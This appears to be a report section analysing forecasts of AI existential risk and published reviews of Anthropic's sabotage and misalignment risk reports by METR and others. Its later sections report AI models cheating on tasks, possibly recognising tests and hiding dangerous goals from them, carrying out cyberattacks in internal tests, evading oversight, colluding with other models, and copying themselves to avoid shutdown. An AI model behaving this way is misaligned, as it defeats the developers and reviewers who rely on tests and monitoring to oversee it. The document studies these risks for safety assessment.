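Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side substantially changed the other's views. They write that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is easier to explain if people look for support for what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range.

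The format may be partly to blame. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and found some excellent and others more like "two 10-year-olds arguing". In a typical unproductive exchange, an expert cited the estimate in Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described slow text threads among mostly anonymous usernames. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

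In April and May 2023 the institute therefore tried a smaller, more intensive discussion. It recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. The sceptics put the probability at about 0.1% and the worried group at about 25%. Participants spent about 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Although Karger thought they came to understand each other's arguments well, the two groups barely converged.

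The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that would settle the dispute, but the best one they found would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. The groups were much closer about the distant future. Over the next 1,000 years, and for a broader set of outcomes that included the loss of at least half the human population, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about when it would become dangerous. Two reviewers grading a claim of "low risk" that gives no date could also be disagreeing about timing without realising it.

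### The predictions that came due

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

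| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so they are weaker evidence for the experts than four independent results would be. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is nearer 2.5, since the experts' average probability was 24.6% and the superforecasters' 9.7%.

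The experts also did worse than the superforecasters at predicting the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the true figure was $7.50. Across all the questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than assuming the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

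The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy didn't show whose long-range estimates to trust, as Karger had hoped it would. One reason may be that participants who disagreed about extinction had made similar short-range forecasts, so the outcomes couldn't show which side was more accurate. The result gives little reason to revise either the 3% or the 0.38% estimate, and it weakens the case for preferring either group because of its reputation. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

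### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as in the tournament as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates for a future in which AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

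| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Conditional estimates separate how capable AI will become from how dangerous it would then be, while a single number combines the two. A panellist who puts the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and who thinks the two futures equally likely, has an overall estimate of 6%. Someone who expects rapid progress and thinks it fairly safe could also say 6%. A reviewer assessing a particular model needs to know which of these views is behind an estimate.

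Both figures for 2100 are below the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. That isn't good evidence that experts have become less worried, because the Forecasting Research Institute recruited a different group and asked a different question. Comparing a panel's answers with its earlier ones is more informative, and the institute has begun to do this. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists revisited a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040.

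Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Whether superforecasters or experts look more worried can therefore depend on whether "catastrophe" means such an event or the death of 10% of humanity. In written explanations, some forecasters said they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before anything reached the larger threshold, which may explain the difference.

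### The same question in other words

The tournament's organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public. When asked for percentages, respondents gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures lie between those of the experts and the superforecasters.

The organisers then asked the same people again, this time for odds in the form "1 in X", and showed them the odds of several rare events, such as death by lightning. The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

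Neither set of answers is a reliable measure of what the public believes. Percentages draw people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, and in ordinary speech "2%" often just means "very unlikely". The examples pull answers lower. When the researchers removed the rarest ones, they found that several people had simply been choosing the lowest odds shown. The test also changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. To test the format against the examples, a commenter on the institute's announcement proposed showing one group percentages that included very rare events and another group odds for fairly common events only.

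Examples of known risks can help people estimate another risk when they have some idea how the two compare. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the odds that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. She knew that stings are probably deadlier than lightning, and the lightning figure helped her turn that knowledge into an estimate. People have much less idea whether human extinction from AI is more or less likely than death by lightning.

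Nobody has run the odds test on the experts or superforecasters. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than 600,000-fold could still be large. If odds lowered the experts' median thirtyfold, it would fall from 3% to 0.1%.

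AI researchers also react to wording. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A different group gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because humans were unable to control AI. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way the first could happen, but no individual contradicted themselves, since each group answered only one version. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The means differed less, at about 16% and 19%, and medians jump easily when most people answer in round numbers.

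The same survey found a larger effect on dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. A safety case that cites one of these medians should also include the question that was asked.

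### Several reviewers of one argument

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. He broke the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power.

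| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems will be possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
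| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Open Philanthropy asked researchers and philosophers to review the report and give their own probabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, gave more than 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%. Most of the other reviewers gave probabilities between 0.4% and 12%.

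The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of nearly four million, although all the reviewers had read the same argument, with its terms defined and its steps numbered. Part of the gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. A reviewer who is "confident" about each of six steps and gives each 90% ends at 53%, while one who is "unsure" and gives each 50% ends at 1.6%, a 34-fold difference. Breaking the argument into steps shows where the reviewers disagree, even though it doesn't resolve the disagreement, and somebody organising a review can use it to decide which premise to discuss.

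Soares objected that multiplying the probabilities of many steps biases the answer downward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute, had earlier called this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step more than about 90%, so each added step lowers the product even if it is nearly certain. When estimating a step, they may also forget to assume that the earlier steps are true. The chain also counts only one route to disaster, and there may be others.

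The failure to assume the earlier premises can matter enormously. Suppose nobody knows whether controlling advanced AI is hard or easy, and each is equally likely. If it is hard, each of four steps towards disaster has a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, every step looks like an even bet, and multiplying 50% four times gives 6%. But the true probability is

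0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 33%.

In the correct chain, the probability is 50% for the first step and rises to 82% for the second, because the first step going wrong strongly suggests that control is hard. Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities, so the error would come from people who didn't give them.

Splitting an argument into steps can also help people judge it. If a conclusion depends on six doubtful claims, it should be unlikely, and writing them out prevents people from accepting a vivid story whole. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that people tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a chain will happen. Splitting the argument up could correct that error or make people underestimate the chance instead. A reviewer can test for underestimation by also listing what would have to go right for a good outcome and multiplying those probabilities. If disaster comes out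 at 5% and a good outcome at 25%, the other 70% is unaccounted for, so at least one of the estimates is too low or leaves out other routes.

### The reference-class objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates this far apart. They recognise three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar past events, as a car insurer does, calculate from a reliable theory, or point to a good forecasting record.

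For AI extinction, they argue, the first method fails because no reference class is close enough. Extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are not evidence of whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second method fails because nobody has a theory that covers technological progress and government. By contrast, astronomers can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts larger than any on record, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to relate an asteroid's size to the damage it would do. The tournament's two groups agreed about natural causes but not about AI, which fits this contrast.

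Forecasters reply that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified the first superforecasters and helped to run the tournament, gives the example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics, but they think human extinction caused by AI is so much more unusual that comparing it with past events doesn't work. Neither side has offered a way to measure how unusual an event must be before the method fails.

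Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't rule out that a forecaster who says 1% is exaggerating a one-in-a-million risk. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one reports it exactly and the other never says less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the two differ on only one question in 100, and by at most one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of a better score under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident errors severely, and about a trillion under the squared-error rule.

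That conclusion holds for ordinary tournaments, but the numbers are huge because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, most of which aren't about rare events. Suppose instead that both answer the same questions, all about events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and ε, where ε is the 1% floor. Under the squared-error rule, the exact forecaster gains ε²/3 per question on average, and the variance of the gain is about ε³/3. A 95% chance of finishing ahead then takes about 2.7 × 3/ε questions, or roughly 800, which would be a large but feasible study.

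Karger wants to test people on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and then on harder cases, such as the chance of being killed by lightning 50 years from now. This could show which people and methods estimate small probabilities well. It couldn't show that the skill carries over to AI extinction, so it would answer the objection about rare events but not the one about reference classes.

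Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that scoring rules penalize forecasters far more for calling a real danger impossible than for exaggerating a remote one, which encourages them to report the higher end of their range. This last point is weaker, because someone unsure of a small risk should report the average of the values they consider possible, and that average is often well above the most likely value.

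If forced to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts, and they consider forecasts of AI milestones more useful than forecasts of extinction. The later check of the tournament gives little support for trusting superforecasters more, since the two groups were about equally accurate overall and superforecasters did worse on AI questions. Milestones were also hard to predict, though they are easier to score than extinction forecasts.

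The two sides disagree less about policy than they seem to. Karger says that officials who debate AI risk already rely on unstated forecasts, and that writing the numbers down lets people see where they differ. He recommends testing a decision with both 0.3% and 3%. If the recommendation is the same, the dispute doesn't matter for that decision. If it changes, the decision-maker should be open about being uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that make sense across a range of estimates, but they add that the policies should be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. When a reader of their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high, they answered that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. A reviewer can accept or reject this principle about government without taking a view on any probability.

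### Paying people to predict each other

Forecasting tournaments usually depend on prompt feedback, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe them as "misaligned" with the study of existential risk for that reason. A payment due in 2100 gives forecasters little incentive, and after an extinction there would be no one to pay. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by having each forecaster predict the median answer of another group, whose answers they can't see. Forecasters earn more the closer they come to that median.

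The idea is that the best way to guess the answer of a group of careful people is to work out the right answer yourself. This would not work for predicting a random passer-by, because you would only have to guess what an uninformed person might say. Karger and his colleagues tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. A third of them received no reward for accuracy, a third were paid for being close to the truth, and a third were paid for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one.

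Reciprocal scoring can replace ordinary scoring when effort brings people closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that effort does this for AI extinction, where there is little evidence to find. They also warn that forecasters can now simply copy the tournament's published medians. A forecaster who expects the next panel to stay near 0.38% can answer 0.4% and win the prize money without thinking about AI. Estimates from successive tournaments might then converge without any new evidence.

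The method also penalises anyone who knows something the other group doesn't. Suppose a reviewer finds a flaw in a safety case and raises their estimate from 1% to 10%. If the panel hasn't noticed the flaw, the reviewer scores better by predicting 1%. A review body that used reciprocal scoring would also need to collect people's own estimates, as the tournament did, and let them share their findings before the panel answered.

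In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, while those most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. People commonly assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own view happens to be near the median will predict the median well. This measure therefore cannot distinguish skill at judging what others think from happening to agree with them, and it does not show that the low estimates are more accurate.

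A prediction about other people's answers is also easy to misread as a probability. In 2025 the institute's expert panel predicted what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the report after critics pointed out that someone could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", just as a pollster can be certain that a candidate with 23% of the vote will lose.

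### Choosing questions with conditional trees

Another approach is to identify earlier events that would change people's forecasts of a distant one. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events they considered at least 10% likely that would shift their estimate substantially. The researchers turned these into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done something as drastic as keeping at least 5% of citizens from voting in a national election.

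Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to change their mind on learning the answer. A question has a low value if the event would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen, or if the event is likely but wouldn't change the forecast.

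Karger's account of the 2023 discussion between sceptics and worried forecasters supplies an example. The sceptics put extinction at 0.1%. They gave a 1% chance that an independent evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If that happened, their estimate would rise to 1%. For the numbers to be consistent, the estimate q that they would hold if it didn't happen must satisfy

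0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × q = 0.1%,

which gives q = 0.091%. The expected change is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.009, or about 0.018 percentage points. The same event would raise their estimate tenfold and yet is worth very little to them as a question, because they don't expect it.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher for informativeness than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The best interview question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, scored 6.3% of the maximum, while the best popular question scored 0.3%. A larger share of the interview questions were about concrete harms and whether AI systems pursue the aims people give them, subjects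 on which the websites had few questions.

These results come from eight people who made quick, difficult judgements, and even the best question would resolve only a small part of their uncertainty. Questions score highly when forecasters expect to learn from them, so the method can miss warning signs that they wrongly consider impossible. A safety team that ranked its monitoring by the sceptics' answers would put the test for self-copying models near the bottom, even though evidence of self-copying might alarm the sceptics more than any other finding. The team could guard against this by also ranking events by how much they would change the estimate if they happened, regardless of their probability.

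The method also relies on people's predictions of how they will react. Someone who says today that a warning sign would raise their estimate to 1% may explain it away when it appears. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking these predictions as their questions begin to close in 2030.

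## Published reviews of AI risk reports and safety cases

Reviewers of risk reports have to give a verdict within weeks, whereas forecasters can wait for some of their questions to resolve. A few reviewers have published their verdicts and reasoning. Like medical case reports, these reviews describe single cases in detail and have no comparison group.

Most of the published reviews are by METR and concern Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk "very low", and later reports took that rating as their starting point. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

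### METR's grading scheme

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. It grades 15 claims, from the overall conclusion to claims about eight specific routes to harm. The reviewers asked three questions about each claim.

- Adequacy of information: did Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or leave ambiguities that it could easily have removed?
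- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and did Anthropic judge the strength of its own evidence correctly?
- Agreement: does strong evidence support the claim, whether it comes from Anthropic's report or from somewhere else?

The reviewers also marked individual problems as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue would probably lead the reviewers to reject the key conclusion, and METR found none.

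The grades for information were uniformly good, but those for rigour and agreement varied. This table counts the 15 claims by both grades.

| Analytical rigour | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Significant issues | 2 | 4 | 1 |

METR fully agreed with every claim that Anthropic had argued well and with two that Anthropic had argued badly, one of which was the overall conclusion. METR could agree with badly argued claims because the question about agreement lets reviewers use evidence from outside the report.

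The scale for issues measures severity by the effect on the key conclusion, so a reviewer who believes the conclusion for other reasons can't call any flaw critical, even one that ruins the developer's argument. Readers who want to know how good the argument is would have to read the comments as well as the severity labels.

### Accepting the conclusion with one claim uncertain

Anthropic supported its conclusion with four general claims. It said that its training methods were relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, and that its tests had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also said that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests, and that limits on the model's abilities would make ambitious harm very difficult while Anthropic's safeguards were in place.

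METR agreed with three of these and rated the claim about hiding as "uncertain". The reviewers expected that the model could recognise some test scenarios as artificial, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. They also listed misbehaviour seen elsewhere. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models the same way. None of this amounted to a dangerous hidden goal, but the reviewers thought it suggested that Anthropic's tests might have missed other problems.

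The "uncertain" grade also weakens a claim that METR accepted. METR could easily agree that the tests found nothing, because that only describes the results. How much the results matter depends on whether the model could have hidden something, so a reader who counts three agreements out of four will overestimate the support.

The overall verdict can still be reasonable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that the model has dangerous goals, a 10% chance that the tests would miss them, and a 1% chance that missed goals would lead to catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 50,000. If the claim about hiding failed completely, so that the tests were certain to miss such goals, the risk would rise tenfold to 1 in 5,000, which many people would still call very low.

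METR published no such numbers, so readers can't tell whether its reviewers reasoned this way. The calculation also assumes that the chance of catastrophe stays at 1% when the tests fail. A model skilled enough to fool its testers is probably better than average at other difficult tasks, so the claim about hiding and the claim about limited abilities could easily fail together.

### Weeks without a major incident

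METR's reviewers also based their verdict on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. They wrote that they would have been less confident otherwise. METR said the same in its summary of an earlier version of the review.

How much evidence those weeks provide depends on how soon a dangerous model would cause visible trouble. Suppose a model with dangerous goals had a 40% chance of causing a major incident in that time, and a model without them had a 2% chance. A period without a major incident would then be 1.6 times as probable if the model were safe (98% against 60%), which is weak evidence of safety. Slower routes to harm, such as quietly undermining safety research, would be unlikely to cause an incident within weeks even if the model were dangerous, so an uneventful period provides almost no evidence against them.

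Evidence from a model's public use also comes too late for a reviewer advising on whether to release it. METR's March verdict therefore doesn't show that the same reviewers would have accepted the same report before release. A more capable successor would start with no record of public use.

### Staff surveys and a missing answer

METR's other major objection in March was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. METR checked this result against Anthropic's documentation for the model, which showed that three of the 16 had originally called such a replacement likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

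The respondents who gave worrying answers may have misunderstood the question, in which case it was sensible for Anthropic to follow up. But METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and couldn't tell how much without a fuller account of it. If Anthropic followed up only with these respondents, it could correct only the mistakes that made the result more worrying. METR graded this a minor issue, even though the follow-up changed the result from 31% of respondents to zero.

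A similar survey drew more criticism in May, when METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field was very low. METR objected that the survey behind this argument had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and badly framed questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

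The reviewers also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the result look more reassuring than it was. In a survey of 16 people, for example, this would change "none of the 15 who answered" to "none of 16". The numbers barely differ, but the person who didn't answer might have been the only one to say yes. In Smithson and colleagues' experiment, people judging art collections often made the opposite, pessimistic assumption and counted doubtful works as forgeries.

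METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it, and said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

The absence of public reports is better evidence here than in the March review. Many people were trying to get useful work out of Opus 4.6, and a user who automated a whole field of research with it would have had good reasons to announce it. A model with hidden aims would have good reasons to avoid notice, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence about what a model might be concealing than about what it can do for its users.

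METR published two versions of each review, one of Anthropic's report as first received and one of the revision Anthropic made in response to METR's comments. In March, the revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR recommends that readers use the original reviews, which is sensible because the errors a developer makes before anyone checks its work help readers judge the quality of documents that no outsider reviews.

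METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is the May update of an earlier review. In the original, METR also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation of research and overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research well before that point. This objection became more important later in the year.

### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

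On 14 August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The rating covers cases where models use their access to an organisation to tamper with its systems or decisions in ways that make later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low" and attributed the change mainly to greater uncertainty.

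Journalists gave more concrete reasons for the change. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company attributed it to recent cybersecurity incidents, and that it had earlier disclosed that three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, connected the new rating to safeguards against biological misuse that had not worked for eleven months on platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on the models. Anthropic found no clearly malicious use when it reviewed the conversations.

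These explanations are compatible, because an incident can show both that a model behaves worse than expected and that the methods used to assess it miss things. Anthropic wrote that discovering the lapse made it think other, unknown problems were more likely. That inference is reasonable, since a company that overlooked one gap for eleven months has probably overlooked others, and the company had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February report.

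As with the actuaries' estimates, how greater uncertainty affects a rating depends on whether the rating reflects the average or the most likely value. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that the risk is 1 in 10,000 and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,700. An incident then reduces the analyst's confidence in the lower figure to 85%, and the average rises to about 1 in 630. If "very low" means anything below 1 in 1,000, a rating based on the average should move up to "low", while one based on the most likely value should stay at "very low".

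Doubt about the evidence doesn't always raise the average estimate of risk. A reviewer may learn that a test was less reliable than everyone thought without learning which way it erred. If the average stays the same, a higher rating overstates the risk, and a decision-maker who then adds a safety margin because the evidence is thin will count the same doubt twice.

The way ratings treat uncertainty can also affect developers' incentives. If uncertainty never affected ratings, a developer could keep a good rating by testing very little. But if developers must raise their risk ratings whenever they discover a gap, those who look hardest for gaps will appear the most dangerous. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, called the August report a moderately positive update because Anthropic had disclosed alarming things that it didn't have to. This judgement assumed that Anthropic was not leaving out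 the worst. A reader who looked only at the ratings would have reached a less favourable view. Recording confidence separately from risk would let a developer admit to a gap without implying that catastrophe had become more likely.

Anthropic effectively did this elsewhere in the same report. It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but said it was less confident, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic therefore raised one rating because of greater doubt and left another unchanged despite it. Both decisions could be right if the misalignment estimate was close to the upper limit of its category and the research estimate was not, but readers can't check this because the categories have no numerical limits.

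### Multiplying words

Verbal ratings also cause a problem inside the argument. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes how Anthropic divided the risk into misalignment it already knew about, unknown misalignment that would appear across most situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. Anthropic treated each part as a product of terms, such as how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how likely the harm is to escape mitigation, and argued for a verbal rating of most of these terms.

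For known misalignment, the ratings are "high", "low" and "low". The likelihood is high because Anthropic has seen examples. If "high" means nearly certain, the product is about 1% when "low" means 10%, and about 1 in 10,000 when "low" means 1%. Because "low" appears twice, two readers who differ tenfold about its meaning differ a hundredfold about the product, and the gap would be larger in a longer chain.

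The LessWrong analysis also identifies the claim on which much of the rest depends, that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without detection. The absence of evidence for hidden misalignment is reassuring only if this claim is true, because models that could avoid detection would be expected to leave no evidence whether or not they were misaligned. METR had graded a very similar claim about Opus 4.6 "uncertain" in March, and the August report covered more capable models. Anthropic listed stronger covert abilities among the limitations of its assessment, as well as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

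That possibility is a good reason to be less sure of the rating. But it casts doubt on both strong and weak test results, as Kumari notes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, so it doesn't show which rating to use.

### Claude's review

Anthropic also published a review by Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers. It gave the model access to internal documents and asked it to assess the report's honesty. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, Mythos 5 described the report as mostly candid. It objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified, that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair.

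Mythos 5's review is useful where people can check it. Someone with access to the internal record can find out whether a section was too reassuring, whatever the model's reasons for objecting to it. Readers outside the company learn that an important incident is missing, but not what happened. They can then treat the gap as information Anthropic chose not to publish rather than something nobody knows.

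The review is much weaker evidence that Mythos 5 is safe. A model without hidden aims would probably write a frank review, but a model that could conceal hidden aims might write the same one, including a few justified criticisms. In its March review, METR had recommended using several different models for important checks and having people verify the results, partly in case a single model missed something important or models colluded. An AI reviewer can read far more documents than a human team can in a few weeks, so it may be best at finding contradictions for people to investigate.

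Honesty is also only one part of a review, because a developer can report everything it knows and still draw the wrong conclusion, or omit information and still reach the right rating.

### METR's October and November reviews

Two outside reviews of the August report followed, and the reviewers had very different access. For the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions during Anthropic's checks. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low, the same combination as in March.

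The November review dealt with automated research. Anthropic's early warning threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the time before AI began to speed it up. In August, Anthropic stated, with less confidence than before, that its models had not reached the threshold. METR examined the question for 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

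METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The best estimate is right at the threshold of a doubling, so it is reasonable to conclude either that the threshold was crossed or that it wasn't. The result also depends on whether the definition counts all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and counting only that share reduces the speed-up to about 1.8 times, which is below the threshold.

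The date matters too, because METR's best estimate was for October and Anthropic's claim was about July. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' findings and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. She was writing about November, so her statement doesn't conflict with the review's more cautious verdict on the July models.

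Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. In the autumn, METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company. This was consistent with its approach in the spring, when it discounted staff surveys that made the risk look small. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the reviewers found only what they were looking for.

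Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most useful, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but argued that the details would help other developers go faster.

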